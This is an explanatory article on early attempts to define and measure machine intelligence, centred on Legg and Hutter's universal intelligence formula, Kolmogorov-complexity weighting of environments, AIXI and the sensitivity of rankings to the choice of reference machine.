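# Early Measures of Progress Toward Machine Superintelligence and the Problem of Defining Intelligence

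## What has to be defined before machine intelligence can be measured

A measure of machine intelligence is an attempt to quantify an artificial system's ability across tasks in general, whereas an ordinary performance figure covers one task, such as translation. From the late 1990s, a small group of researchers worked on such measures with two distant goals in mind, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. An AGI system could do the range of cognitive tasks that people can do, though researchers set the threshold differently. A superintelligent system would exceed the best humans across virtually all cognitive tasks. Estimating how far off these systems were required a definition of intelligence that does not depend on being human, a set of tasks, a rule for weighting them, and a score that somebody could compute.

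In 2011, Shane Legg told an interviewer that researchers did not agree on what intelligence is or how to measure it. Legg had finished a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* in 2008 and co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. The interviewer had asked whether people should work out how to make a human-level machine safe before trying to build one. Legg saw a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody yet understood the thing they would be making safe.

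### Definitions and tests

What intelligence is and how to measure it are separate questions, and *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) deliberately keeps them apart. (Marcus Hutter is the computer scientist with whom Legg did most of this work.) A definition fixes what the word "intelligence" covers, while a test is a procedure that someone can carry out in a finite time to estimate it.

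They compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s random when it has no significant regularity, which means it can't be compressed. No procedure can check for every possible regularity, so in practice people run a set of statistical tests. A sequence that passes them all may still follow a rule. The binary digits of pi, for example, do well on the usual tests, but a short program can generate them.

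If "random" were defined as passing a particular battery of tests, the digits of pi would wrongly count as random, and so would any patterned sequence designed to pass. Legg and Hutter concluded that researchers should state the concept in its strongest form, accept that their tests fall short of it, and work on improving the tests.

The psychologist Edwin Boring took the opposite view in 1923, when he wrote that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, a January 2026 review of six families of definition, Chen borrows four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: a good definition stays close to ordinary usage, is exact, is fruitful for science, and is simple. Chen treats testability as a sign of fruitfulness, so a definition that nobody can apply has a defect, and Boring's has the advantage that people can already apply it.

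Defining intelligence before measuring it matters more with machines than with children, because a developer can build or train a system to answer one fixed set of test questions and nothing else. If intelligence is defined as performance on those questions, nobody has grounds for calling the resulting score misleading.

### Why the older yardsticks fell short

The best-known test was Alan Turing's. He proposed in 1950 that a judge converse by teletype with a machine and a person, and that we accept the machine as intelligent if the judge cannot tell them apart. McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, calls the test one-sided. A machine that passes should be considered intelligent, but a machine might be intelligent and still know too little about people to imitate one. Legg and Hutter made the same objection and added others. To pass, a machine has to hide how fast it does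 arithmetic and fake typing errors. Results also vary with the judges, and at least once a person failed because, a judge explained, no human could know that much about Shakespeare.

The philosopher Ned Block argued that a gigantic look-up table of stored answers could pass the Turing test with no intelligence at all. Legg and Hutter granted that this argument applies to every test of outward behaviour, including their own measure. They did not see this as a problem, because they cared about whether a system could solve a huge range of problems, even if it did so with a table.

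The Turing test's pass-or-fail result is a bigger problem for measuring progress than either objection. A developer whose program is far from passing can't use the test to tell whether this year's version is better than last year's. Legg and Hutter observed in 2007 that almost no AI research aimed at passing it. The result is just as uninformative about differences between programs that pass, which a measure of superintelligence would have to detect.

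IQ expresses intelligence as a number. William Stern's original quotient divided a child's mental age, as judged by the test, by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. Modern testers instead place each person on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, in the United States, usually a standard deviation of 15. Legg and Hutter accepted IQ as a measure of people because the scores are stable and predict academic performance. They saw a problem in using it for machines because an IQ is a rank within a population. On the modern curve, a score of 200 is six and two-thirds standard deviations above the mean, which about one person in 76 billion should reach, so there is almost nobody left to rank against at about the point where superintelligence would start.

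Ranking machines against other machines is no better, because the population changes with every new system. The human reference group changes too, and Chen cites the Flynn effect, a rise in test performance of 5 to 25 points per generation that forces test makers to keep recalculating the average. Chen also points out that a rise from 50 to 55 might be a large advance for a machine but look insignificant on a scale calibrated to people. McCarthy said flatly that programs do not have IQs, and gave the example of digit span, the number of digits a child can repeat back. Digit span correlates well with a child's other intellectual abilities, but any computer, however limited, can repeat digits.

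Digit span is one of several skills that lost their standing as signs of intelligence in this way. Mental arithmetic once looked like a hallmark of intelligence, and so did chess, until programs played it largely by brute-force search. McCarthy's account of machine performance helps explain why: programs do impressively well at a task when it requires only mechanisms that researchers already understand. People then tend to stop counting the task as evidence of intelligence. A measure based on admired human skills would therefore show very little progress, because people would drop each skill once machines mastered it.

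### The competing definitions

Researchers trying to measure machine intelligence wanted an absolute scale that did not depend on a human population or on a list of skills that would become outdated. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathered 70-odd definitions they could choose from. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, defined intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems. Ben Goertzel, who was building a general AI system, defined it as achieving complex goals in complex environments. McCarthy called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Pei Wang, who has worked on the definition since the 1990s, defined it as a system's ability to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources.

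Whether a task is "hard" or "complex" depends on who is doing it. Long multiplication, for example, is hard for people but trivial for a calculator. Chen's main objection to definitions of this type is that what counts as complex varies between test-takers, and varies even more between people and machines. McCarthy's wording avoids this problem, but he did not think it settled the matter. Asked in November 2007 whether there was a solid definition of intelligence that did not refer to human intelligence, he replied "Not yet", because researchers could not say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent. Legg and Hutter's full proposal is dated December 2007.

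Legg and Hutter reached their definition of intelligence by drawing three common features from ten definitions by psychologists. Intelligence belongs to an individual interacting with an external environment. It has to do with success, which implies a goal, though the definitions leave the goal open. The stress on learning and adaptation also implies that the individual does not know in advance what it will face. Legg and Hutter combined these features into the definition on which their later mathematics rests. An agent is intelligent, on this definition, to the extent that it has the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition leaves out reasoning, planning and the other faculties listed in longer definitions, because they regarded intelligence as the effect of such capacities and did not want to guess which ones a machine would need. The agreement among the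 ten definitions should be treated with caution, because Legg and Hutter say they chose them for their similar perspective.

Legg and Hutter disagree most sharply with Wang about resources. They held that a clause about limited resources in a definition of intelligence is either superfluous, if every real system has limits anyway, or wrong. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person because its brain is smaller. *Playing Taboo with Intelligence*, an essay that starts from much the same wording, argues instead that what an agent achieves should be divided by the resources it spends, since a gift of ten billion dollars would greatly increase someone's ability to achieve goals without changing their intelligence. This example does less damage to Legg and Hutter's definition than it seems to, because money is part of an agent's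 situation and a tester can put every agent in the same situation. But computing power is inside the agent, and their definition gives a warehouse of processors the same credit as a laptop that gets the same results. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls the definition powerful for building theory but says it does not address resource constraints or real operating conditions.

Wang's alternative is hard to score from outside. According to Chen, adaptation in Wang's sense depends more on effort than on outcome, so a system can make the best possible use of what it has and still fail. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving task success a slightly larger role, in line with how people talk about clever animals and human experts.

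Chen finds no widely agreed definition of intelligence, but places the family that includes both Legg and Hutter's definition and Wang's among the closest to a consensus. The evidence offered is a survey published in 2018, in which 56% of respondents agreed with Wang's version. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) reduced Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions and other literature to ten criteria, then asked 303 researchers which ones mattered to their own use of the word. Generalization came first with 86%, followed by adaptability and reasoning with 83% each. Goal achievement got 55%. This result counts less against Legg and Hutter's goal-based definition than it might, because the questionnaire explained goal achievement as accomplishing defined objectives and "optimizing for specific tasks", which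 is nearly the narrowness that their phrase "a wide range of environments" rules out. Generalization and adaptability are much closer to what they meant.

Chen's own objections are that the definition covers too much and that nobody can test it fully. Some viruses infect several host species and tardigrades survive freezing and high pressure, yet few people would call either intelligent. These examples count against using the definition as a yes-or-no test. On a graded scale, a tardigrade can score near the bottom, since toughness would not help it with most of the problems one might set. The objection about testing still holds because no one can list every environment. Any real test has to use a sample of environments, and the choice of sample can bias the result.

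The lack of an agreed definition has practical effects. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the same system can qualify as AGI under one definition and fail under another. When a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in a model in 2023, people largely agreed about what the model did but argued about whether that counted as AGI. The argument continues. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, published by Daily Nous, describes a *Nature* commentary in which four academics argue that, by reasonable standards, generally intelligent machines already exist.

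### Agents, environments and rewards

To turn their sentence into mathematics, Legg and Hutter used a framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and reward. An agent, which can be any system, human or machine, chooses an action. The environment, which is whatever the agent interacts with, returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. The agent's aim is always to collect as much reward as possible.

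The tests use rewards because a tester cannot assume that a machine understands instructions. Dog trainers have the same problem, so they feed a dog when it gets a trick right. As animal researchers know well, a low score on such a test may mean that the subject could not do the task, or only that it never worked out what the task was.

Legg and Hutter give the example of the Two Coins Game, in which a player guesses whether two tossed 50-cent coins will show zero, one or two heads. A correct guess wins both coins, worth a dollar, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so a player who always guesses "one" earns 50 cents a round on average and cannot do better. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the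 time, two heads come up 64% of the time and one head 32%, so a player who always guesses "one" earns half as much as a player who always guesses "two". The agent is not told about the bias, but will discover it if it keeps count of the results.

This interaction produces a history of observations, rewards and actions, $o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2 a_2 \ldots$. The agent, written $\pi$, is a rule that uses the history so far to give a probability for each possible next action. The environment, written $\mu$, is a rule that uses the same history to give a probability for each possible next observation and reward. These definitions don't specify how either one works internally. Because the environment determines the rewards, choosing an environment also means choosing the agent's goal.

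Legg and Hutter treated reward as coming from the environment, which they acknowledged was a simplification. In people, reward arises inside the body, as with the pain of touching something hot, so a more accurate model would have a separate goal system between the agent and the world. They kept reward in the environment because an agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum forever.

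*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) questions whether everything worth calling intelligent fits the loop of observation, action and reward, because programs that generate images or video often have no clearly marked environment. One can make them fit by treating the prompt as the observation, the picture as the action and a tester's rating as the reward, but then the goal depends on who the tester is.

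### Occam's razor and the length of programs

A single game yields one score, but a general measure of intelligence has to combine scores from a great many environments. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that adding these scores together assumes the environments are comparable. Legg and Hutter made that assumption, but they still needed a principle for giving some environments more weight than others. They used Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

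Ordinary intelligence tests already rely on a preference for simple rules. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10, because they assume the $k$-th number is $2k$. But the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6, 8, and then 58. The formula $2k + c(k-1)(k-2)(k-3)(k-4)$ fits the four given numbers for every value of $c$, because the added term is zero at each of them, and adjusting $c$ can make the fifth number anything. The four numbers are therefore no more evidence for 10 than for any other answer, and test makers mark 10 correct because it comes from the simplest rule.

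The simplest rule can be false. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to twenty $10 notes in turn, asks "Yes or no?" each time, and hands over the note whenever the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says yes. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth, and a player who has not noticed the pattern may say no and survive. A measure of intelligence should still rate the sensible player higher, which it can do only by averaging over many environments in which simple patterns usually hold.

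To weight environments by simplicity one needs a number for simplicity, and Legg and Hutter used Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) : \mathcal{U}(p) = x \,\}$$

Here $x$ is a string of 0s and 1s, $p$ is a program, $l(p)$ is its length, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the reference machine, the universal computer (in effect, the programming language) that runs the program. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Most strings cannot be shortened much, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Of the $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, fewer than one in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. An environment is a rule that can be written as a program, so it also has a complexity, and Legg and Hutter's measure gives simpler environments more weight.

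Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe an intricately structured environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Its program is long, but an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score.

The value of $K$ depends on the reference machine. In a language with a built-in command for the digits of pi, for example, the program for pi is one word long. But any universal computer can simulate any other if given a translating program, so changing the machine adds at most the translator's length to $K$, whatever the string. A translator of a few thousand bits hardly matters for a string of a trillion bits, though it can matter a good deal when programs are very short. Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the reference machine can alter which of two agents scores higher.

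McCarthy also mentions a harder limit, which is that no general method can establish that a given program is the shortest. If a program of 10,000 bits could compute the complexity $K$ of any string, a few added lines would make it go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The enlarged program would still be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would have printed a string that no program that short can print. The supposed program therefore cannot exist, and a usable test has to replace $K$ with something computable.

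## Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter used Kolmogorov complexity in their formula, even though it can't be computed, because they were defining intelligence and left the test for later. In their 2007 paper, they decide, in order, how to score an agent in one environment, which environments to include, and how much weight to give each.

### Adding up the rewards

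An agent receives rewards one cycle at a time, so its measured success depends on when the rewards are totaled. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first has about 90 and the second 36. The second catches up at cycle 640, and after 1,000 cycles it leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much one values early rewards over late ones.

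The standard solution in reinforcement learning is discounting, which multiplies the reward in cycle $i$ by $\gamma^i$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is ten cycles ahead and about 0.004 if it is 100 cycles ahead. An agent that maximises the discounted sum plans about $1/(1-\gamma)$ cycles ahead, which is 20 in this example. Legg and Hutter objected that, whatever the horizon, some task needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They also wanted a single measure, and discounting gives a different one for each value of $\gamma$. They considered replacing $\gamma^i$ with $1/i^2$, which makes an agent look ahead in proportion to its age, but then found a simpler solution.

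They admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value of agent $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ is then just the expected total:

$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbf{E}\,[\,r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \cdots\,] \le 1$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward in the first cycle, $r_2$ the reward in the second and so on, and $\mathbf{E}$ is the average over all the ways the interaction could go, since both agent and environment may involve chance. The limit keeps the sum finite, and each environment's schedule of rewards determines how much timing matters. Discounting had served both purposes. One environment might give rewards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, while another gives nothing until cycle 1,000 and then gives 1. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, adds that because the set includes every environment of this kind, it covers every possible preference between sooner and later rewards. Without the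 limit or a similar condition, the value may not exist. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of an environment whose rewards alternate between 1 and −1 forever, so the running total never settles.

### Which environments count

Legg and Hutter wanted "a wide range of environments" to be as wide as possible, but they could not include every possible rule for producing observations and rewards. There are uncountably many such rules, too many for each to have a finite description. No computer could run an environment that lacks a finite description, so nobody could test an agent in it. Most of these environments would also have little structure for an agent to learn. Legg and Hutter therefore included only computable environments, those whose probabilities a program can calculate.

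This still leaves infinitely many environments, with no limit on their complexity. Environments can also be random, because the definition only requires that a program can compute the probabilities of what happens. No program can print the results of a typical endless series of coin tosses, but a very short one can compute the probability of each side as one half.

Some critics objected that the real world may not be computable. Legg and Hutter answered that no law in standard physics is incomputable. Quantum computers, for example, can be faster than ordinary ones, but an ordinary computer could compute anything they can, given enough time. Even if physicists found an incomputable process, a computable approximation of the world would be accurate in a huge range of situations. An agent that coped with computable environments would therefore probably cope with the real world.

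### The weight of each environment

A plain average over infinitely many environments is impossible, because equal weights would add up to infinity however small they were. Legg and Hutter therefore used unequal weights, giving simpler environments more so that the measure would reward agents for using Occam's razor. An environment $\mu$ has weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of its shortest program. They halved the weight for each extra bit because a bit has two possible values. They measured length on a reference machine where no valid program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1.

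The universal intelligence of an agent, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where $E$ is the set of computable environments with limited total reward. To get the score, one takes the agent's expected reward in each environment, multiplies it by that environment's weight, and adds up the results. The score always lies between 0 and 1.

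Because the formula gives problems unequal weights, the "no free lunch" theorem does not apply to it. The theorem shows that all search methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts the same, and some critics concluded from it that a universal measure of intelligence is impossible.

The weights do not depend on how difficult an environment is. Legg and Hutter call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex, so an environment that always gives the maximum reward is easy, even if the environment itself is complex. A simple environment that always gives the maximum reward is equally easy, but Occam's razor makes it more probable, because the razor concerns which description of the world is likely to be true, not how easily an agent can earn rewards there. Weighting by difficulty would treat the two environments alike, and the measure would no longer reward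 agents for using the razor correctly.

Legg conceded that weighting by the simplest good solution "may have some merit", because some prediction algorithms do something similar and work well in practice. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) describes the lack of a real measure of difficulty as a recurring problem in turning the formula into a test. This is a fair complaint about tests, since a tester who picks environments for their simplicity may spend much of the test on ones that every agent finds easy.

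In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, a short survey from the same month, Legg and Hutter (2007) also suggest a way to give more weight to knowledge of the world. The tester can measure complexity relative to background knowledge $D$, such as Wikipedia, replacing $K(\mu)$ with $K(\mu|D)$. The program for a history quiz is long if it must contain all the answers but much shorter if it can look them up in $D$, so the quiz would receive more weight.

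### A worked example

Suppose only three environments exist, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits. A generalist earns a moderate reward in the first two and a little in the third, while a specialist performs perfectly in the third and poorly in the others.

| Complexity | Weight | Generalist's reward | Weighted | Specialist's reward | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.1500 | 0.1 | 0.0250 |
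| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.0156 | 0.1 | 0.0031 |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0.2 | 0.0002 | 1.0 | 0.0010 |
| Score | | | 0.166 | | 0.029 |

A plain average would give the two agents almost the same score, 0.43 and 0.40. With the weights, the generalist scores nearly six times as much as the specialist, whose perfect result adds less than 0.001 to its total. This example is simpler than the real sum, which has infinitely many terms. Nobody can compute the complexities exactly, and most interesting environments would need far more than 10 bits.

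*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises this bias towards simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance on the rest almost completely determines the score. No single environment above 100 bits can change the score noticeably, but there are enormously many of them, and their combined weight depends on the reference machine.

### From random moves to planning ahead

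To see whether the formula ranks agents sensibly, Legg and Hutter applied it to a series of imaginary ones. The lowest-ranked agent in the series acts at random, and only an agent that was trying to fail would do worse. The random agent gets some reward, because some environments give reward whatever the agent does, but it misses even the most obvious patterns.

They then considered Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its value in the chess environment is very high, but that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. Legg noticed that Deep Blue even scores below an agent that can only learn to continue the sequences 0000... and 1111..., because those sequences have such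 short programs that they have more weight than chess.

Legg admitted that this ranking is counterintuitive, but thought such cases arise only with artificial constructions, since any person who can play chess can also continue a row of zeros. He wrote in 2008 that the field had gone backwards when judged by universal intelligence. Early AI researchers had worked on simple but general reasoning, and later ones on increasingly specialised systems.

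A basic learning agent does better than the random agent or Deep Blue. It keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the highest expected next reward, and otherwise it acts at random. This lets it exploit some of the structure in many environments.

The basic learner fails when the right action depends on its own previous action. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that gives a reward only when the agent switches between "up" and "down". The best strategy is to alternate, but the basic learner keeps going back to whichever action has earned the best rewards so far. An agent whose table covers the last two actions, observations and rewards can learn to alternate.

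Neither of these learners can plan, which Legg and Hutter show with a playground slide. In cycle $k$, an agent at the bottom can rest, for a reward of $2^{-k-4}$, or climb, for no reward. After climbing, it slides down in the next cycle, and sliding in cycle $k$ earns $2^{-k}$. An agent that looks only at the next reward will rest, and if it rests forever, its rewards add up to 1/16. An agent that alternates between climbing and sliding earns 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on, for a total of 1/3. To discover this, an agent must add its estimates of the next two rewards, as Legg and Hutter's two-step planner does.

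The ranking of these agents is plausible, but Legg and Hutter argued for it informally and calculated no scores. They reasoned that each new learner can exploit everything the previous one could, and more. The new learner can still do worse in some environments, as they had shown with the sensible player who is shot for saying yes to the thirteenth note, so the ranking depends on such environments having little total weight. They also admitted that with more complex agents it is usually hard to establish which scores higher.

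Legg and Hutter could not say where people would fall on the scale. A person should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses, and most computable environments look nothing like the world those senses evolved for. They wondered whether people would not score very highly compared with some machine learning algorithms, but said it was difficult to know without experiments.

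### AIXI and the top of the scale

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined before the formula existed. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff worked out an ideal method for predicting sequences, and in the late 1990s Hutter extended it to agents whose actions affect what happens next. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by $2^{-K(\mu)}$. After each observation, it raises the probabilities of the environments that made the observation likely. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the greatest expected total reward.

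In the worked example, the three environments' weights give them probabilities of about 89%, 11% and 0.3% before AIXI has observed anything, so it acts mainly as if it were in the simplest one. If it then observes something that could never happen there, AIXI rules that environment out, and the probability of the 5-bit environment rises to 97%. AIXI then plans mostly for the 5-bit environment, while still allowing for the third.

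No agent can improve on this procedure under the formula, so Legg and Hutter define the upper limit of universal intelligence as

$$\bar{\Upsilon} = \max_\pi \Upsilon(\pi) = \Upsilon(\pi^{\mathrm{AIXI}})$$

Legg points out that the limit applies to all future machines, however powerful their hardware and algorithms. The limit also gives superintelligence a formal meaning, as a score close to the maximum. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls AIXI a mathematical model of a "super intelligent agent". However, superintelligence more often means exceeding the best humans, and the formula cannot show where that begins until somebody knows what the best humans would score.

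Hutter had already devised a way of ordering agents to fit AIXI's equations, and the formula comes from that ordering, so AIXI's place at the top is no evidence that the formula is right. Legg says that AIXI is the most intelligent agent "by construction", and only after one removes the discounting in Hutter's original version. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the condition that AIXI and the measure must use the same reference machine.

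Better support comes from theorems about AIXI. Hutter proved that its behaviour becomes optimal in any environment where a general agent's behaviour can become optimal. He also proved that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The first result concerns the long run, and Legg notes that proofs of rapid learning are impossible in some settings and were still missing in others.

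AIXI can never run on a computer, since it needs the exact value of $K$. Legg also proved limits on the programs that might stand in for it. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, a second program can run the first and always output the opposite of its prediction, which takes only a few extra lines of code. The first program therefore gets every bit wrong on a sequence that is hardly more complex than the program itself. Legg also proved that a program able to learn all sequences up to a given complexity must itself be complex. Beyond a certain level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents mathematicians from proving that any particular program has this ability.

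### Eleven proposals compared

Legg and Hutter also rated their definition against ten other proposals, using twelve criteria. Nine were whether a proposal was valid, informative, general, unbiased, formal, objective, fully defined and practical, and whether it covered a wide range of ability. The other three were whether it was "dynamic" (took learning into account), "fundamental" (would not be made out of date by new technology) and "universal" (was not centred on people). The table below gives counts of their verdicts.

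| Proposal | What the machine has to do | Yes | Debatable | No | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Converse like a person | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Total Turing test | Also see and handle objects like a person | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Inverted Turing test | Judge who is human as a person would | 0 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Toddler Turing test | Pass as a young child | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Linguistic complexity | Converse, with marks for vocabulary, sentence length and so on | 1 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
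| Text compression | Store text in as few bits as possible | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Turing Ratio | Compete with other systems at many tasks and games | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Psychometric AI | Excel at all established human intelligence tests | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Smith's test | Solve problems generated by an algorithm | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| C-test | Complete letter sequences of graded complexity | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
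| Universal intelligence | Earn reward across all computable environments | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In Legg and Hutter's own ratings, universal intelligence fails only on practicality, though they said that some of the ratings would be debatable. Criteria such as "formal" and "fundamental" describe what they had set out to achieve. They also rated their measure as clearly unbiased, although they had conceded that the choice of reference machine can change which agent ranks higher.

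For anyone who wants to measure a real system, the measure's failure on practicality matters more than the eleven criteria it met. The C-test met the practicality criterion and failed only one, because it doesn't test learning through interaction. Legg and Hutter outlined a practical version of their measure, in which a tester would generate environments as random programs, run the agent in each, and weight the results by program length. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) later implemented a version of this.

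### The giant look-up table

When Legg and Hutter presented the formula at conferences, the most common objection was that an equation for intelligence was obviously wrong. One of the two researchers chased a critic out of the building and down the street asking for a reason, but did not get one. The second most common objection was that the formula was obviously right and everybody already knew it.

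Block's argument about a gigantic table of stored answers is more serious, because such a table could score arbitrarily close to the formula's maximum. Total reward in any environment is at most 1, so rewards that arrive after some very late cycle barely affect the score. A finite table listing AIXI's choice for every possible history up to that cycle would lose only those late rewards, and a larger table would lose even less. Nobody could fill in such a table, however, because AIXI's choices are not computable.

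Legg and Hutter, who judged a system only by what it could do, accepted this. They took the same view of John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without knowing the language. They said understanding was relevant to what they wanted to measure only if it affected performance, in which case the score already reflected it.

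Judging by results works for the definition because the formula covers every computable environment. A lookup table with a very high score would cope with almost anything, including situations its builders never thought of. Judging by results fails for a finite test, because a table could contain only the answers to that test's questions. A high test score is therefore evidence of general ability only if the tester has kept the questions secret or can generate new ones.

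A definition published in April 2026 separates tables from algorithms by including the system's size. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defines the intelligence density of a system $S$ as

$$\mathcal{I}(S) = \frac{\log N(S)}{C(S)}$$

where $N(S)$ is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and $C(S)$ is the length of its full description, in bits. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help to describe the other more briefly. Choi considers a table with a reply to every possible 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words. It needs $10^{400}$ entries, whereas the observable universe has about $10^{80}$ atoms. Its density is about $10^{-400}$, because the description grows with every entry while the numerator grows only with the logarithm of their number.

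Choi illustrates the difference on a smaller scale with multiplication. A table of the 100 products of single digits takes about 700 bits and has a density of about 0.01. Tables for larger numbers have lower densities. A program for long multiplication stays the same length however large the numbers get, so its density grows without limit. Choi calls this "knowing" the domain, as opposed to memorising it.

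By this standard, a short program that adds numbers of any length knows addition, but a circuit that adds numbers of up to 64 digits does not, because longer numbers would need a bigger circuit. The two give identical answers up to that limit. Legg and Hutter's formula depends only on behaviour, so it could never distinguish two agents that always behave identically. Measuring Choi's density requires looking inside the system. The density also applies to one domain at a time, so a calculator program can have a very high density in arithmetic and no ability at anything else. The measure must also require correct answers, because a short program that merely repeats its input produces endlessly many different outputs too.

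### Whether computing cost belongs in the definition

Legg and Hutter's formula does not measure how much computation an agent uses. The agent and the environment take turns, and the environment waits until the agent acts. An agent that thinks for a century before every move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves instantly. Agents do score higher for learning from few observations, because an agent that needs more observations misses early rewards.

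Legg and Hutter's scale is hard to reconcile with their view that a definition of intelligence need not mention limited resources if the limits are unavoidable. If they are unavoidable, the best possible agent is the best one that can run within them, yet the agent at the top of the scale, AIXI, needs infinite computation. A developer can compare two real programs by score without worrying about this. But the gap between a real program's score and AIXI's includes both improvements that better algorithms could bring and improvements that no physical machine could achieve.

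In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang defines intelligence partly by the ability to cope with too little time and memory, which Wang considers the central problem that intelligence solves. AIXI, the agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, does not have this problem because its unlimited computing power lets it examine every possibility, so it falls outside Wang's definition. Wang's definition describes the conditions of real systems better than Legg and Hutter's does, but it does not come with a scale for measuring how far one system is ahead of another.

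Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposed two mathematical measures of intelligence. "Pragmatic general intelligence" measures how well a system achieves goals in environments, but weights the goals and environments by how likely they are in a chosen setting, because people and practical AI systems are partly specialised. "Efficient pragmatic general intelligence" adjusts this result for the computing resources the system used to achieve its goals.

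Adjusting scores for the amount of computing used helps with comparing algorithms, but it can hide how much a system can do. A trivial program that achieves very little with almost no computing could have a better ratio than a system that solves hard problems in a large data centre. Someone who wants to know whether machines are approaching superintelligence needs the unadjusted score, and can report the computing used next to it. Legg and Hutter held a similar view. They called getting the most intelligence from each unit of computing a key goal of AI, but treated this efficiency as separate from intelligence.

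Choi's density also divides by a measure of resources, but that measure is only the length of the system's description. It leaves out running time and working memory. A program that took a thousand years to multiply two numbers would have the same density as one of the same length that took a second.

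## How the weighting of tasks can change the ranking

Legg and Hutter's formula does not specify which reference machine to use for measuring program length. They expected the choice to matter little for highly capable agents, as long as the machine was simple. They gave no proof, and later researchers found reference machines that put almost any agent near the top of the ranking and AIXI near the bottom.

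### What a constant number of bits can do

Changing the reference machine changes an environment's complexity by at most a constant, the length of a translating program. But the formula halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity, so a 100-bit translator could divide the weight by about $10^{30}$. Because the translator's length is only an upper limit, some environments may become more complex while others become less complex, which could change the ranking of agents. If every environment's complexity increased by the same amount, every agent's score would shrink by the same factor and the ranking would stay the same.

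In the earlier worked example, the generalist beat the specialist by 0.166 to 0.029, although the specialist earned 1.0 in the third environment and the generalist only 0.2. Now suppose that on another machine the third environment takes 2 bits instead of 10, and the other two stay the same. That difference of eight bits, which is what a computer typically uses to store one letter, raises the third environment's weight from 1/1,024 to 1/4, and the specialist wins by 0.278 to 0.216.

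Much larger changes are possible. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes a string of a million coin tosses, which almost certainly has no short program on an ordinary machine, and defines a second machine on which the one-bit program "0" prints that string. A program starting with "1" runs the rest of its code on the ordinary machine, so the second machine can still compute everything the first can, with programs one bit longer. But the probability that a random program prints the string is more than one half on the second machine, compared with about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ on the first.

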